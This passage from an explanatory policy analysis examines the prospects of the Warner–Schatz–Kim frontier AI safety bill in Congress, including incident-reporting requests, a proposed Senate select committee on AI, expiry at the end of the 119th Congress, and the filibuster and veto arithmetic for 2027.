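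House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. That is faster than the Warner–Schatz–Kim bill would require even for an imminent threat. The Democrats can only request this information now, but from January they will be able to subpoena records of past incidents without Trump's signature or any Republican votes. They could not use subpoenas to set safety standards or make a company wait 45 days before releasing a model.

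Other Democrats want to go much further than Warner. Crowell & Moring reported that Ro Khanna of California was planning a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until Congress had put safeguards in place. In early December, a new advocacy group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier development and budgeted at least $1 million for it. Such proposals could make Warner's bill look moderate to Republicans. They could also split Democrats between those who would accept testing and reporting and those who think a bill that lets development continue is not worth passing.

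### A Senate committee on AI

Several senators thought Congress first needed a better forum for writing AI laws. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked for a bipartisan select committee on 9 September, and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico did the same on 24 September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Luján argued that AI policy is spread across too many committees, and that working groups cannot build expertise or sustain oversight as a permanent body could.

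John Hickenlooper of Colorado raised the idea again in November, when Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen were competing to lead the Senate Democrats. Hickenlooper withheld his endorsement and asked both for a "day one plan" on AI regulation. Van Hollen supported a joint committee. Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance Committee chairman, wanted to see the details first, and Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others made no sense, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Schumer had not taken a position when Democrats re-elected him on 1 December. In the House, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their authority.

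The committee's powers matter more to the Warner–Schatz–Kim bill than whether the committee exists. Luján's proposed committee would hold hearings and recommend policy but would "complement, not displace" existing committees, so the bill would probably still go to Commerce. A committee with the power to write legislation could give the sponsors a second route if Cantwell preferred her own plan. But the Senate would have to settle that committee's membership and jurisdiction before it could work on any bill, which could take months.

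### The end of the 119th Congress

Bills that have not become law expire at the end of each two-year Congress. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the day the 120th convenes, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. If their bill has not become law by then, Warner, Schatz and Kim would have to reintroduce it under a new number and collect any cosponsors again. The same applies to the sponsors of the July bill, the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

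Starting again sets this bill back little, since it had made no progress in committee. It also lets the sponsors change the text. They could add a right to a quick court hearing, which might win over some Republicans, or state clearly whether the safety standards apply to models that a developer uses only internally.

To pass the bill before 3 January, the sponsors would have to either request unanimous consent again, which Cruz could again block, or get the bill into one of the year's last large bills. Trump could also stop a late bill without a formal veto. The Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or return a bill. If Congress adjourns in the meantime and he does nothing, the bill dies and Congress cannot override him. The 119th Congress would end before the ten days ran out on any bill that reached Trump after 22 December.

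### Passing the bill in 2027

In the new Senate, most bills will still need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a vote by refusing to end debate. If all 56 Democrats supported the bill, its sponsors would need four Republicans. Finding four looks possible for some kind of AI safety bill. Hawley wants mandatory testing, Kennedy proposed a kill switch, and Cruz told reporters in November that he hoped for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". But Hawley's bill would put the Energy Department in charge of testing, and Cruz has objected to giving Commerce as much power as this bill would. Tillis, who worked with Warner in 2024, did not run for re-election.

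This is why the National Law Review thought the 60-vote rule favoured bills with Republican sponsors, such as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The House could pass a safety bill with Democratic votes alone, but somebody would first have to introduce one there, and Trahan's would be the obvious choice. The Warner–Schatz–Kim bill might therefore have a better chance as part of another bill. For example, its 45-day access period could fit into Cantwell's framework, because her auditors would need time with a model before release.

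Trump would then have to sign it. In September he said that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a hint that he would not sign new AI rules. But he was not threatening to veto a particular bill, and the company accord he signed two weeks later left room for legislation. The National Law Review suggested that heavy Republican losses might lead the administration to reconsider, but no public statement by Trump since the election clearly showed that he had.

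Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats look for common ground with the legislative framework the White House published in March. The Associated Press's summary of the framework lists child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education about AI, but not testing frontier models. Democrats could combine the two agendas in one bill, though Daniels doubted that they could easily do so and also convince voters that the party had dealt with all their concerns.

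If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. Democrats would need 11 Republican votes in the Senate, nearly three times as many as they would need to end a filibuster, and up to 31 in the House. Members of a president's party rarely vote against him in such numbers, and Republicans are unlikely to start with a bill that has no Republican sponsor.

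Attaching the bill to next year's defence act or a spending bill would make it harder for Trump to veto, because he would also have to reject military policy or government funding. He vetoed the defence act in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him. Warner has used this kind of bill to pass AI provisions, but the NSA center that Congress created in 2024 had to rely on companies' consent. A board with power over the largest AI companies would be much harder to get through the private negotiations over such a bill.

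The National Law Review doubted that Congress would pass comprehensive AI legislation before attention turned to the 2028 presidential election, unless a major incident occurred. Nat Purser, the audit advocate, was more hopeful, telling the Associated Press that public engagement and new state laws had created "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". Both may be right, because Congress could pass a deal on incident reports and audits without the enforceable standards that distinguish this bill.
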